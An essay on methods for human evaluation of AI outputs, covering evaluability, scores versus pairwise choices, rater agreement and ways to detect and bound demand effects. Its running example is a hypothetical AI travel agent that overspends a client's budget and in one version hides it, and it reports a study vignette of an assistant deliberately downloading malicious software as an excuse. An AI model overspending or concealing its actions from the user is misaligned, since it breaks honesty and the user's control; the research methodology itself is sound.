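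Hsee argues that features differ in *evaluability*, which is how easily a person can tell whether a value is good or bad without a comparison. Anyone can see that a torn cover is a flaw. But few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number hardly affects the price when they see that dictionary alone. When they see a second dictionary, they can compare the entry counts, and the number affects the price more.

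In another of Hsee's experiments, 112 students set salaries for one or both of two programmers. One had better grades, and the other had written more programs in an unfamiliar language called KY. Students who saw only one candidate also rated how well they could judge each feature, from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea). Their ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for KY experience. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports the average offers.

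| What students saw | 70 KY programs, grade average 3.0 out of 5 | 10 KY programs, grade average 4.9 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| One candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Here the difference between the candidates was clear when separate groups judged them and weak when they were judged side by side, the opposite of the dictionary experiment. Most of the change came from the candidate with lower grades, who was valued $6,400 higher when judged beside the other than when judged alone, while the other candidate was valued $1,500 lower.

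Hsee (1998) found that people valued a dinnerware set of 24 intact pieces above a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones, but only when they judged the sets separately. An AI-written summary with 24 sound points might likewise be rated above one with 31 sound points and three obvious mistakes when each is judged alone. In that case the raters could be right, because a false claim in a summary does more harm than a broken dish in a set.

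### When will preferences reverse?

Suppose two travel agents both stay within budget. One compared 10 hotels and sends a tidy itinerary. The other compared 40 hotels and sends an itinerary full of typing errors. Tidiness is worth *e* points to raters, and the extra searching is worth *h* points once they can appreciate it. When raters see one agent alone, only a share *k* of *h* affects their scores. The thorough agent's lead is then

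h − e side by side, and kh − e alone

so the preference reverses if *e* lies between *kh* and *h*. With e = 0.5, h = 0.9 and k = 0.3, the thorough agent leads by 0.40 points side by side and trails by 0.23 alone.

The two versions in the main travel-agent example differ in only one feature, so raters have nothing to trade off. Evaluability therefore predicts a smaller effect in separate evaluation, but no reversal. Raters who see only the undisclosed version read an itinerary, and nothing shows them that a sentence is missing. If this halves the 0.30-point effect, a between-subject study needs four times as many raters to detect it, about 3,140 instead of 785.

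This prediction conflicts with the surveys by Jordan and colleagues, in which effects were about 20% smaller when people answered twice. Both could be true, because most people already have views about welfare or affirmative action and don't need a second wording to form one. Evaluability would therefore have had little effect in those surveys. Views about AI agents are probably less settled, but whether showing both versions enlarges the effect still needs to be tested.

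Evaluability also depends on the feature and on the rater. People can feel that a room is too cold without comparing it with another room, but they have to learn what a hotel should cost. Hsee and colleagues describe how ratings should change as people learn more about a feature:

- If they know only that more is better, ratings should hardly vary with the value.
- If they know the neutral point, they should rate everything above it as good and everything below it as bad.
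- If they know the best and worst possible values, ratings should rise steadily, and more steeply when the range is narrow.

In their example, two applicants have test scores of 610 and 590. Evaluators who learn that the average is 500 should think well of both, while those who learn that it is 600 should approve of only one. The $800 limit works the same way for the travel agent. Raters may score a $790 trip and an $810 trip quite differently, yet give similar scores to trips that cost $900 and $920.

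A researcher who wants raters to judge each output alone, but with enough information to do so, can give them a standard in the instructions. For example, the instructions could say how many hotels such agents usually compare. This makes the feature easier to judge without revealing the other condition.

### Why one group rated 9 above 221

If the researcher doesn't supply a standard, raters use their own, which can depend on the item they are rating. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked separate groups how large a number was, from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"). The group that judged 9 gave it a higher average rating than the other group gave 221. Birnbaum argued that people compare 9 with other single-digit numbers, among which it is large, and 221 with other three-digit numbers, among which it is small.

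That explanation turned out to be wrong for this pair of numbers. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with different response scales in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, and the result reversed.

| Response scale | Average for 9 | Average for 221 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10, first experiment | 6.10 | 4.51 |
| Slider without numbers, recorded as 1 to 10 | 2.61 | 3.79 |
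| 1 to 10, second experiment | 6.03 | 4.31 |
| 1 to 1,000, divided by 100 | 0.29 | 2.18 |

On the original scale, more than half of the people who judged 9 answered "9". They apparently took the scale to be the range of numbers under discussion, which someone judging 221 couldn't do.

Birnbaum's general warning still held, though. Using the slider, Leong and colleagues found that separate groups rated 9 above 009 (2.43 against 1.94) and −2 above 2 (2.37 against 1.58), although presumably everyone in the study knew that 2 is more than −2. Leading zeros bring to mind a range of three-digit numbers, and a minus sign brings to mind negative ones.

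This is a minor worry for the two versions of the travel-agent story, because both are likely to remind raters of the same kind of software. It matters much more if one group judges an AI agent and another judges a human travel agent who did the same thing. Raters might compare the human with professionals who phone before spending a client's money, and the AI with chatbots that invent hotels. If both average 4, the researcher can't conclude that people hold them to the same standard. Asking both groups "How acceptable was this, compared with what you would expect from a human travel agent?" would reduce the problem.

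Greenwald (1976) pointed out in *Within-Subjects Designs* that a between-subject study has a context too, namely the single condition that the person sees. Hiding the other version prevents one influence on the rater, but the rater still judges in a context.

### Scores and choices on the same AI text

The best-known evidence on AI outputs comes from *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), which collected people's judgements of replies written by Alpaca-7B, a small and now long outdated language model. In one format, people scored single replies from 1 to 7. In the other, they saw two replies to the same instruction and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers then turned the scores of two replies to the same instruction into a choice, so a 5 beat a 4, and two 5s tied.

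On this count, scores and choices disagreed in 59% of 500 comparisons. The breakdown shows that direct contradictions were much rarer.

| Scores and choices | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Same reply wins in both | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in scores, a winner in the choice | 27.5% |
| A winner in scores, tie in the choice | 17.5% |
| Opposite replies win | 14.2% |

The 59% covers the last three rows. In more than three quarters of those cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Scores can easily tie on a seven-point scale, especially as about 80% of them were above 4. A person who gives two replies a 6 may still prefer one of them.

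When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time, compared with half the time under guessing. For the whole table, kappa is only 0.11, so scores and choices agreed little more than they would by chance.

But people who used the same format also disagreed often. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choice with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one of the two was a tie. Under the same rule, the table above gives 63.1% agreement between scores and choices. Changing the format therefore seems to have affected the result about as much as changing the rater. The comparison is rough, because the majority choice of three people varies less than one person's choice, but it makes the headline figure much less alarming. To isolate the effect of format, a study would need to use each format twice, with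 different raters, and compare disagreement between formats with disagreement within each format.

The paper's more worrying result is about which model appears best. Bansal and colleagues improved Alpaca in two ways, both of which used a reward model to pick the best of 64 attempts at a reply. A reward model predicts how good a reply is, and here one was trained on scores and the other on choices. An AI judge supplied the training labels, but people took part in the final evaluation, which measured every version against an older OpenAI model on 553 new instructions.

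When people made choices, the original Alpaca won 33.9% of the time, the version trained on scores 39.2% and the version trained on choices 45.1%. When people gave scores, the two improved versions did almost equally well, with gains of 5 and 4.3 percentage points over Alpaca. A developer would have picked the version trained on choices with some confidence if people had made choices, but would have seen no reason to prefer it if they had given scores.

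The sample is small for such a conclusion. If all the judgements were independent, the 5.9-point gap in the choice format would be about twice its standard error, but the difference between the two formats' gaps would be only about 1.6 times its standard error. The same pattern appeared with an AI judge, which makes it more credible.

Even if the pattern is real, evaluability may not be the cause. The abstract mentions a comparison in which people gave denser replies higher scores but cared more about accuracy when choosing. The main text describes one in which people chose the denser reply but gave it a lower score. These examples conflict, so they don't show that any particular feature matters more when people see two replies together.

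Scores and choices also differ in two respects, which Hsee and colleagues call the *evaluation mode* (alone or side by side) and the *evaluation scale* (what the person has to answer). The dictionary experiment changed only the mode, since everybody named a price. Bansal and colleagues changed both. Adding a third group to the travel-agent study could separate the two effects. This group would read both versions on one page and score each from 1 to 7. If their scores match those of people who saw one version, the choice question explains any difference between scores and choices. If their scores match the choices instead, the difference comes from seeing the other version.

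### AI managers and AI assistants

Side-by-side presentation might also change how people judge AI behaviour relative to human behaviour. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes two experiments about an employee who refuses to help a selfish colleague. The researchers chose this case because most people won't call the refusal good or bad, so their reaction to someone else's verdict shouldn't just reflect whether they agree with it.

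In the first experiment, each participant saw one manager's verdict, and participants accepted human and AI verdicts about equally. In the second, each participant saw two managers with opposite verdicts. Participants favoured the AI over the human only when the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. When the verdicts were swapped, they favoured neither. They also showed no clear preference when both managers were human or both were AIs.

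These results don't establish that comparison revealed a difference that separate evaluation had hidden. The second experiment also introduced a disagreement and made people take a side in it. Whether a manager is human or an AI may matter only as a way to settle a dispute, and there is no dispute when people judge one manager alone. Also, a significant result in one experiment and a non-significant result in the other don't show that the two effects differ.

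A proper test compares the effects directly. Hsee used one for the dictionaries, which divides the change in the difference between A and B by its standard error:

t = [(A − B side by side) − (A − B alone)] / √(variance of the side-by-side difference + variance of the separate difference)

This test needs a lot of raters. If the travel-agent researchers recruited 785 raters for separate evaluation and 196 to score both versions side by side, each format would have 80% power to detect an effect of 0.30 points. The standard error of the difference between the two formats' effects would then be 0.15 points, so the test would have 80% power only if the effects differed by at least 0.42 points, which is more than the 0.30-point effect each format could detect.

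People can also treat AI and human managers differently without seeing both. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2026) describes six experiments in which more than 2,500 participants imagined a dispute at work with a bonus or promotion at stake. They learned that either a human manager or an AI had decided for or against them, and they accepted decisions against them much more readily from the AI. So separate evaluation doesn't always give the null result found with one manager. Perhaps people find it easier to weigh the source of a decision when the decision is about them.

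*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested whether one assistant's misconduct damages people's opinion of others like it. In the first study, 720 people read about a chatbot or a human assistant. The assistant either deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with its work or downloaded ordinary software. Participants then rated how likely such assistants in general were to behave immorally, from 1 to 7. The misconduct raised the average rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbot assistants and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. The two increases didn't differ significantly.

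In the second study, with 684 people, one AI's misconduct damaged opinions of AIs in general, but one human's didn't damage opinions of humans in general. This time participants rated both groups, so they knew that the study was about humans as well as AIs. But Manoli and colleagues had also named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans instead of "assistants". That wider group alone could easily explain the result, since one dishonest assistant is weak evidence about eight billion people, so the study can't show whether knowing about the comparison made a difference.

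The data might allow a partial test. Participants answered the sets of questions in random order, so some rated all AIs before they reached any question about all humans. If the sets appeared on separate pages and the researchers recorded the order, they could analyse these earlier answers alone, as in a first-answer estimate.

In Manoli and colleagues' first study, people judged the human assistant more harshly than the chatbot after the misconduct, with published averages of 5.30 and 4.53 for likely immoral behaviour. Manoli and colleagues report the opposite for this study. They also report that people judged the chatbot less harshly than the human in the second study, which makes the results look like a reversal between formats, but the averages from the first study don't support that.

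In *The human-authorship halo*, raters always saw a human's text and an AI's text side by side and chose the one that better matched a given style. They picked the AI's text 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. Authorship labels clearly affect choices between two texts. Nobody judged a labelled text alone, so the experiment can't show whether labels have more influence in joint evaluation than in separate evaluation. The evaluability hypothesis gives no firm prediction either, because readers may already have a strong opinion of "AI-generated" text before they see an alternative.

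### Do raters agree more when they choose?

A common argument for pairwise choice is that raters agree more. In principle they should, because choices remove differences in how people use the scale. If one rater gives two travel agents a 5 and a 4, and another gives them a 3 and a 2, their scores don't match, but both would choose the first agent.

The results are mixed. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, had eight people judge how well captions matched images. Comparisons took less time than direct ratings and produced higher agreement on average. But Santhanam and Shaikh (2020), in *Understanding the Impact of Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, found that a continuous scale produced more consistent judgements of dialogue systems' replies than either ranking or a scale with a few fixed steps. They gave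 each format to a group of 40 crowd workers. How well ratings work therefore depends on the scale, and a poor scale can make comparisons look better than they are.

Agreement is also hard to compare across formats. Bansal and colleagues report that one person's score differed from the average of three others' scores by 1.08 points on average, while choices matched 62.7% of the time. These two figures can't be compared directly. A fair comparison has to use the same measure for both formats, for example by converting scores to choices and checking how often two people pick the same winner.

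In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared four formats on the same eight texts, two from each of four language models. The formats were scores, yes-or-no questions, pairwise choices, and picking the best and worst of four texts, and five people used each one. GPT-4 came first and Mistral last under every format, and the two models in between changed places only under pairwise choice. With so few people, that swap could easily be due to chance.

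Pairwise choice was by far the most expensive format. Popp and colleagues estimate that comparing the eight texts would cost about €2,300 with choices and €69 with scores, although sample-size estimates based on five people are unreliable. Choices took people 61 minutes on average, compared with 26 for scores. Three of the five complained that the task was tedious, and some resorted to skimming. Much of the difference in time comes from having everyone compare every text with every other. Eight texts make 28 pairs, and forty would make 780. A developer who compares two versions of one model needs only one pair per prompt, so the disadvantage mostly disappears.

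### Why agreement isn't validity

Agreement depends on which items the researcher picks as well as on the format. In Thurstone's law of comparative judgement, a model from 1927 that underlies much work on pairwise choice, a rater picks the better item with probability

p = Φ(d/s)

where *d* is the average difference between the items, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference across judgements, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a point. Two raters then pick the same item with probability p² + (1 − p)².

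In the travel-agent study, *d* is 0.30 and, if a rater's two scores correlate at 0.5, *s* is 1.5. So 58% of raters should choose the agent that tells the user, and two raters should agree 51% of the time. That is barely above the 50% expected by chance, although the effect is real and 196 raters would probably detect it. If telling the user raised the average score by 1.5 points, two raters would agree 73% of the time under the same format. A researcher can therefore raise agreement just by dropping the close pairs, which are often the ones a developer needs help with.

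Raters can also agree because they all rely on the same irrelevant feature. Most people comparing two long itineraries might pick the tidier one because checking forty hotels takes an hour. Showing authorship labels could have the same effect if raters choose whichever text is labelled as human-written.

The usual remedy is an outside standard, but it has to be independent of the study. Popp and colleagues compared all four formats with an automatic measure of how closely each text resembled a reference answer, and found strong correlations. But they had also used that measure to select the worst texts, so some of the correlation came from how the texts were chosen. Better standards would be errors confirmed by a specialist, or what users do later, such as whether they let the agent book another trip.

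### Which judgement does the researcher need?

People usually read one AI reply at a time. Separate evaluation is therefore the natural way to predict how they will react to a reply, and for that purpose, features that matter only when replies are compared deserve little weight. A developer who picks the winner of thousands of side-by-side comparisons may put effort into improvements that users never notice.

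Ordinary users differ somewhat from raters who see only one item. Someone who has used travel agents for a year knows what a good itinerary looks like and what an agent normally reports. A first-time rater lacks that standard, so the user's reaction may be closer to that of someone who has just seen both versions. Hsee and colleagues treat separate and joint evaluation as the ends of a continuum for this reason, and give the example of a house hunter who views homes one at a time but remembers the earlier ones. A rater who scores a second version on a new page is also somewhere in the middle.

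Developers and policymakers choose between versions, so joint evaluation suits them better. It also helps when a feature is important but hard to judge alone. Users who see only one itinerary can't easily tell that it omits a disclosure, so their satisfaction with it is poor evidence that the omission is harmless.

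## How can demand effects be detected?

Raters who read both versions of the travel-agent story can easily guess that the study is about disclosure. This could lead to a *demand effect*, a change in answers caused by what raters believe the researcher wants to find, such as a higher score for the agent that tells the user. The most informative check is to ask some raters for higher scores and others for lower ones. Under certain assumptions, this gives a range that contains the average score raters would have given if they were not trying to please the researcher. Other methods require fewer resources, but their results are easier to misread.

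### Belief, motive and ability

The hypnosis researcher Martin Orne tried to find a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it unless they were hypnotised, but he failed. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes giving people about 2,000 sheets of additions, with 224 sums on each. They were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In another version, people had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still carried on for hours. They explained afterwards that they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people per group, but they illustrate how willing people are to do what an experimenter asks.

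Orne concluded that participants want the study to succeed. They treat it partly as a puzzle, working out the hypothesis and then behaving in a way that supports it. He called the cues they use *demand characteristics*, which include the recruitment notice, rumours about the study, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Orne thought that even the dullest student who takes the same test twice with something in between will realise that the researcher expects a change. A rater who scores two travel agents that differ by one sentence has a similar clue about what the researcher expects.

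A demand effect occurs only if the rater forms a belief about the hypothesis, wants to act on it, and is able to. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, explain why any of these may be missing in an online survey. Someone who sees only one version must separate the experiment from the rest of the questionnaire, imagine the conditions they haven't seen, and work out which answer would support the hypothesis. They may also be indifferent to the researcher's hopes, or want to frustrate them. But crowd workers need good approval rates to qualify for future jobs, which gives them a reason to please the researcher even if they don't care about the research.

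Orne thought that people play the "good subject" largely without being aware of it, and suspected that the most powerful cues convey a study's purpose without making it obvious. When the purpose is obvious, people may try so hard to be honest that they bias their answers away from the expected result.

Randomisation doesn't solve the problem, because the condition itself can be the cue. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, split the observed effect into parts. For the travel agent, this gives

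observed effect = true effect + demand in the disclosed group − demand in the undisclosed group

If both groups raise their scores by 0.2 points to please the researcher, the difference between them stays the same. But if the disclosed group adds 0.1 and the undisclosed group subtracts 0.1, a true effect of 0.1 looks like 0.3.

### Biases that look like demand

*Social desirability* is the tendency to give answers that make the rater look good, whatever the researcher hopes to find. Suppose a company wants to show that people don't mind when an AI agent overspends without telling them. A rater who wants to please the company will score the silent agent higher, while a rater who wants to seem principled will score it lower. If the researcher instead hopes to find that people value honesty, both motives lower the silent agent's score, so their effects are hard to tell apart.

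Researchers can check for social desirability by asking raters whether they have virtues that are too good to be true. According to a World Bank blog post, Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran did this when they evaluated a school programme on gender attitudes in India. Before the programme, they used a version of the Crowne–Marlowe questionnaire to ask pupils about traits such as never being jealous. If disclosure affects ratings much more among raters who claim such virtues, social desirability is a plausible reason. But a high score on this questionnaire is weak evidence that someone wants to help the researcher.

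Consistency pressure comes instead from the rater's own earlier answers. Some raters may also have a stake in the findings. A person who wants governments to ban AI agents might give both travel agents a 1, whatever they think the researcher expects.

### Wording that gives the answer away

Question wording is one of the cues researchers control most easily. Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, describe how wording could favour one model over another when people evaluate AI-written text. For example, "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" presupposes that A is more fluent, whereas a neutral question would ask how the two compare in fluency.

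Instructions can have the same effect less visibly. In another of their examples, a researcher has built a model that makes sentences more formal, and it ends every sentence with a full stop. The researcher mentions in the instructions that a full stop is more formal than an exclamation mark. Raters then have an easy way to pick the researcher's model, and they know the researcher approves of it. The researcher might also illustrate "formal" with sentences that happen to resemble the model's output. A researcher can do all this in good faith, because people who have spent months reading one model's sentences may come to think that good sentences look like those.

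These examples are hypothetical, and Schoch and colleagues didn't measure how much such wording changes ratings. They did find that readers usually can't check for it. Of the 81 text generation papers they sampled from 2019 and 2020, 51 included human evaluation, and only 8 of those reported the wording of their questions.

In the travel-agent study, a title such as "Honesty in AI agents" could raise scores for the agent that tells the user and lower them for the one that doesn't. Asking "How acceptable was it to keep the user in the dark?" would be even worse. A researcher can test a suspect phrase by randomly giving half the raters a neutral one, but a difference in scores wouldn't prove a demand effect, because raters may have understood the two wordings differently.

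The layout can also reveal which model produced an output. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, recommend shuffling the display so that "A" doesn't always stand for the same model. They mainly worry that raters rely too heavily on whatever they see first, but shuffling also makes it harder for raters to learn which outputs the researcher is promoting.

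Telling raters that "there are no right or wrong answers" removes only part of the demand effect. An early version of the bounding paper (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) treats this phrase as another signal of what the researcher wants, in this case a natural answer. Raters who don't fully believe it will weigh it against the other cues.

### Asking what the study was about

The most obvious check is to ask raters at the end what they think the researcher wanted to find. Orne recommends beginning with a very general question, pressing people to guess if they say they don't know, and asking about specific hypotheses only much later. The person asking shouldn't know how the participant behaved in the experiment.

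These precautions are necessary because neither participants nor researchers want to discover a problem. Participants suspect that their answers will be disqualified if they know too much about the study, and researchers don't want to lose data. Orne calls this a "pact of ignorance". Crowd workers who fear losing a payment have even more reason to say they noticed nothing.

If the effect of disclosure appears only among raters who guessed the hypothesis, demand may explain it. Orne found this pattern in one of his hypnosis studies. But raters make the guess after scoring and may base it on their scores. A rater who was angry with the silent agent may conclude from that anger that the study is about honesty.

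Differences in how carefully raters read can also produce a larger effect among those who guess the hypothesis. Suppose 40% of raters read closely, guess the hypothesis correctly, and give scores 0.75 points higher because of the disclosure. The other 60% skim, miss the disclosure and guess wrongly. The effect is then 0.75 points among correct guessers and zero among everyone else, even though no rater tried to please the researcher.

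Raters who are asked what a study was about may base their guesses on their own behaviour, so Orne suggests asking people who haven't taken part. A new group from the same population reads the instructions and the story but gives no scores, then says what the study seems to be about. If hardly anyone can tell, raters are unlikely to share a belief that would push their scores in one direction. The new group can also predict how they would have scored the agent. If their predictions match the real scores, demand could explain the result, but the match could also arise because people can often predict their own reactions. Orne describes the technique as an approximation rather than a proof.

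Participants who are asked what a study is about often give vague answers. *Information Experiments* (Haaland, König and colleagues, 2024), a review of studies that give people information and measure how they respond, reports that participants' beliefs about a study's purpose are usually diffuse and uncertain. This is reassuring, but even wrong guesses can distort the comparison if they differ between the two conditions. For example, raters of the silent agent might think the study is about honesty, while raters of the other agent think it is about budgeting.

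### Telling raters the hypothesis, or paying them to confirm it

Researchers can avoid the problem of after-the-fact guesses by telling a random half of the raters beforehand, "We expect people to find the agent more acceptable when it tells the user." They don't tell the other half the hypothesis. Within each half, some raters read the disclosed version and some the undisclosed one. If the effect of disclosure is larger among raters who were told the hypothesis, those raters have acted on it.

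If the two effects are equal, the researcher needs to check whether the information changed what raters believed the hypothesis was. Everyone may have already guessed it, in which case both halves could contain the same large demand effect, or the informed raters may have skipped the sentence. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* measured what participants thought the hypothesis was and confirmed that the information had changed their beliefs. If the sentence is so blunt that raters overcorrect against the hypothesis, informing them could shrink the effect even in a study where subtler cues had enlarged it.

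The comparison also needs many raters. In the between-subject format, detecting a 0.30-point change in the effect takes about 3,140 raters, four times as many as detecting a 0.30-point effect. Detecting a 0.15-point change takes about 12,560.

A stronger version increases the contrast between groups by giving them opposite hypotheses, each with a believable reason. In a study of hypothetical hiring decisions, Mummolo and Peterson told some participants to expect more interviews for candidates whose names suggested they were white, because of that group's historical advantages. They told others to expect more for candidates with African American names, because companies want to diversify. For the travel agent, one group could read that people value honesty, and the other that a message about overspending draws attention to the overspending.

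Raters might know the hypothesis but not care whether their answers support it, so Mummolo and Peterson offered some participants a bonus for answers that did ($0.25, according to the World Bank post). Comparing uninformed, informed and paid raters helps to show what keeps raters from supporting the hypothesis. If the effect is the same in uninformed and informed raters but larger in paid ones, raters were able to support the hypothesis but had too little reason to without the bonus. If the effect is the same in all three groups, they probably couldn't work out how to support it or didn't believe they would get the bonus.

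A large effect in the paid group shows what raters can do when they have an unusually strong motive, but it is weak evidence about unpaid raters. Anyone who sees both travel agents could earn the bonus by giving one a 7 and the other a 1. Payment can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Orne mentions work by Robert Rosenthal in which paying experimenters for "good results" markedly reduced their bias, perhaps because it made them too aware of their own wishes.

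### Hiding the purpose

Researchers often try to prevent the belief from forming. They might describe the travel-agent study as a survey about holiday planning, and vary the airline, the hotel and the tone of the itinerary as well as the disclosure. Mummolo and Peterson give a real example of a cover story, in which a researcher studying implicit racial attitudes told participants the study was about "people and places in the news".

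Disguising a study's purpose is mainly a precaution against demand effects. To test for them, researchers can randomly assign raters to a disguised or a transparent version and compare the effects. A smaller effect in the disguised version suggests demand, but it could also arise because raters who have to keep track of airlines and hotels pay less attention to the disclosure. Asking raters afterwards whether the agent mentioned the overspending would help distinguish the two explanations. Even if the disguise works, raters may form another theory about the study's purpose and act on it.

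A more elaborate approach is an *obfuscated follow-up*, in which the researcher invites the same people to a seemingly unrelated study days or weeks after the experiment. Haaland and colleagues recommend using a different consent form and layout, and the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog suggests having a different organisation and survey team run the follow-up. Everyone gets the same questions and no new treatment, so no cue in the follow-up differs between the groups.

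In the travel-agent study, the follow-up could ask how comfortable people would be letting an AI agent book a holiday. If those who had read about the honest agent were still more comfortable, a wish to please the first researcher would be an unlikely reason. If the difference had disappeared, the researcher wouldn't know whether demand had caused it or people had forgotten the story. The method therefore suits lasting attitudes better than judgements of a single output. It also fails if people recognise that the follow-up is connected to the first study, and an ethics board may not accept the concealment it requires.

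### Placebo questions and placebo conditions

A *placebo question* is about something the treatment shouldn't affect. Both versions of the travel-agent story contain the same itinerary, so disclosure shouldn't change answers to "How clearly was the itinerary laid out?" If it does, some raters may be rating the honest agent higher on every question because they think the researcher wants it to score higher.

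A halo effect or a reasonable inference would look the same. Haaland and colleagues describe *cross-learning*, in which people who receive information about one subject also revise their beliefs about another. For example, people who learn how immigration affects jobs may change their minds about its cost to taxpayers. A question about whether the agent had chosen a good hotel would therefore be a poor placebo, because a rater could reasonably infer that an agent that reports its overspending is also careful about hotels.

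Demand effects are still possible when answers to a placebo question do not change. Raters who have correctly guessed the hypothesis know which question it concerns, and can change only their answer to that question.

Orne also describes a placebo condition, which has the cues of an experiment without its treatment. Researchers had reported that people deprived of sight and sound had strange experiences and did badly on tests. Orne and a colleague put people in a well-lit room for four hours with ice water and a sandwich, so they were deprived of very little. One group had signed release forms and had a red "panic button". The experimenters told the other group that they were just controls and gave them no button. The first group showed more of the expected effects, and only the cues could explain the difference.

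For the travel agent, the researcher could show raters two versions that differ only trivially, such as "Here is your itinerary" and "Your itinerary is below", and introduce the study in the same way as the real one. If raters consistently favour one version, the presentation may be making them look for a difference. If they don't, the result is only partly reassuring, because raters can't tell from a trivial change which version the researcher prefers.

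### First answers and later ones

In a within-subject study, raters give their first score before they know that a second version exists. If the effect is larger in second answers than in first ones, raters may have worked out the hypothesis when they saw the contrast. This comparison requires no extra raters, but it is the same weak test used to detect a carryover gap, and demand is only one of several possible causes of a gap. Seeing the second version also makes the disclosure easier to evaluate, which could enlarge the effect even if raters aren't trying to please the researchers. Raters may also feel pressure to answer consistently, which could shrink the effect and hide a demand effect of the same size.

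First answers are also subject to demand effects. A study title such as "Honesty in AI agents" influences raters before they read anything else, so comparing first answers with later ones can detect only the demand that the second version adds.

### Asking for higher and lower scores

De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) say in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects, and that bounding works well where concerns remain. In experimental economics, good design mostly means the precautions that Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, list as standard in published work. Researchers use neutral descriptions, show each person one condition or reveal conditions one at a time, keep answers anonymous, attach real money to decisions, and publish their instructions. Most of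 these precautions carry over to AI evaluation, except for the payments, because a judgement of acceptability has no correct answer to reward.

*Bounding* means deliberately creating demand in both directions. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth use two kinds of request. In a travel-agent study, the weak one would be "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will give higher scores than they normally would". The strong one would be "You will do us a favour if you give a higher score than you normally would". Other groups get the same requests with "lower" in place of "higher". The phrase "who are shown these instructions" makes the weak request truthful, because the researcher does expect higher scores from people who read it.

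Let L be the average score after a request for lower scores and H the average after a request for higher ones. The *natural average* is what raters would give if they had no wish to please. The method rests on two assumptions:

- *Monotonicity*: the average without any request lies between L and H.
- *Bounding*: the natural average also lies between L and H.

Researchers can check the first assumption by including a group that gets no request, but they can't check the second directly because nobody observes the natural average.

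Here are some invented results for the travel agent.

| Version | Asked for lower scores | No request | Asked for higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the user | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Did not tell the user | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |

With the subscript 1 for the agent that told the user and 0 for the one that didn't, the true effect lies between

L₁ − H₀ and H₁ − L₀

The lower limit of the effect is 4.9 − 4.8 = 0.1, and the upper limit is 5.1 − 4.6 = 0.5. Even if demand had raised the honest agent's scores and lowered the silent agent's by as much as the requests did, disclosure would still have made the agent more acceptable. However, the size of the effect is uncertain by a factor of five. If the two ranges had overlapped, demand could have produced the whole effect, though the overlap wouldn't show that it had.

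The same table allows a less cautious estimate. When both groups get the same request, their beliefs about what the researcher wants should be more alike, so more of the demand effect should cancel when the groups are compared. The difference between the groups is 0.3 whether both are asked for higher scores, both are asked for lower scores, or neither gets a request. This agreement is encouraging, though the calculation needs further assumptions.

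### When the range misses the truth

The second assumption fails if the request is weaker than the cues already in the study. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth model a rater's belief as a number from −1 (certain that the researcher wants low scores) to +1 (certain that the researcher wants high ones). If the study's own cues would produce a belief *c*, and the request alone would produce a belief *r*, the two together produce

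(c + r) / (1 + cr)

Suppose the cues point weakly towards low scores (c = −0.3) and the researcher asks for high ones (r = 0.6). The combined belief is 0.37, so raters who want to please will score above their natural level, as the method requires. If the cues are stronger (c = −0.7), the combined belief is −0.17. Raters still think the researcher wants low scores, so H falls below the natural average and the range does not include that average.

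A request should therefore be just strong enough to outweigh the existing cues, because a stronger one makes the range wider than necessary. The weak wording is probably enough when each rater sees one version and the questions are neutral. The strong wording is safer when both versions appear side by side under a revealing title. Neither wording works on people who assume researchers lie about their aims, because they will ignore the request.

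A request can also change the natural answer itself. A rater who reads that the researcher expects higher scores might conclude that agents often go slightly over budget and that most people accept it. The new score may then be sincere, because the rater's view of what is normal has changed.

The method can tolerate some *defiers*, raters who do the opposite of what the researcher asks, as long as the raters who comply outweigh them. Suppose a request for higher scores leads 80% of raters to score 0.1 points above their natural level, but irritates the other 20% into scoring 0.6 points below theirs. The average changes by 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.04, so the supposed upper limit is below the natural average. If the request for lower scores works normally, L is still below H, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the failure.

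To look for defiers, de Quidt and colleagues had 1,002 people perform a task twice, first without a request and then with a strong one. Only about 5% moved in the opposite direction to the request. If raters scored the travel agent twice in this way, some apparent defiers would just be hesitating between a 4 and a 5, and pressure to be consistent could keep other raters from changing their scores.

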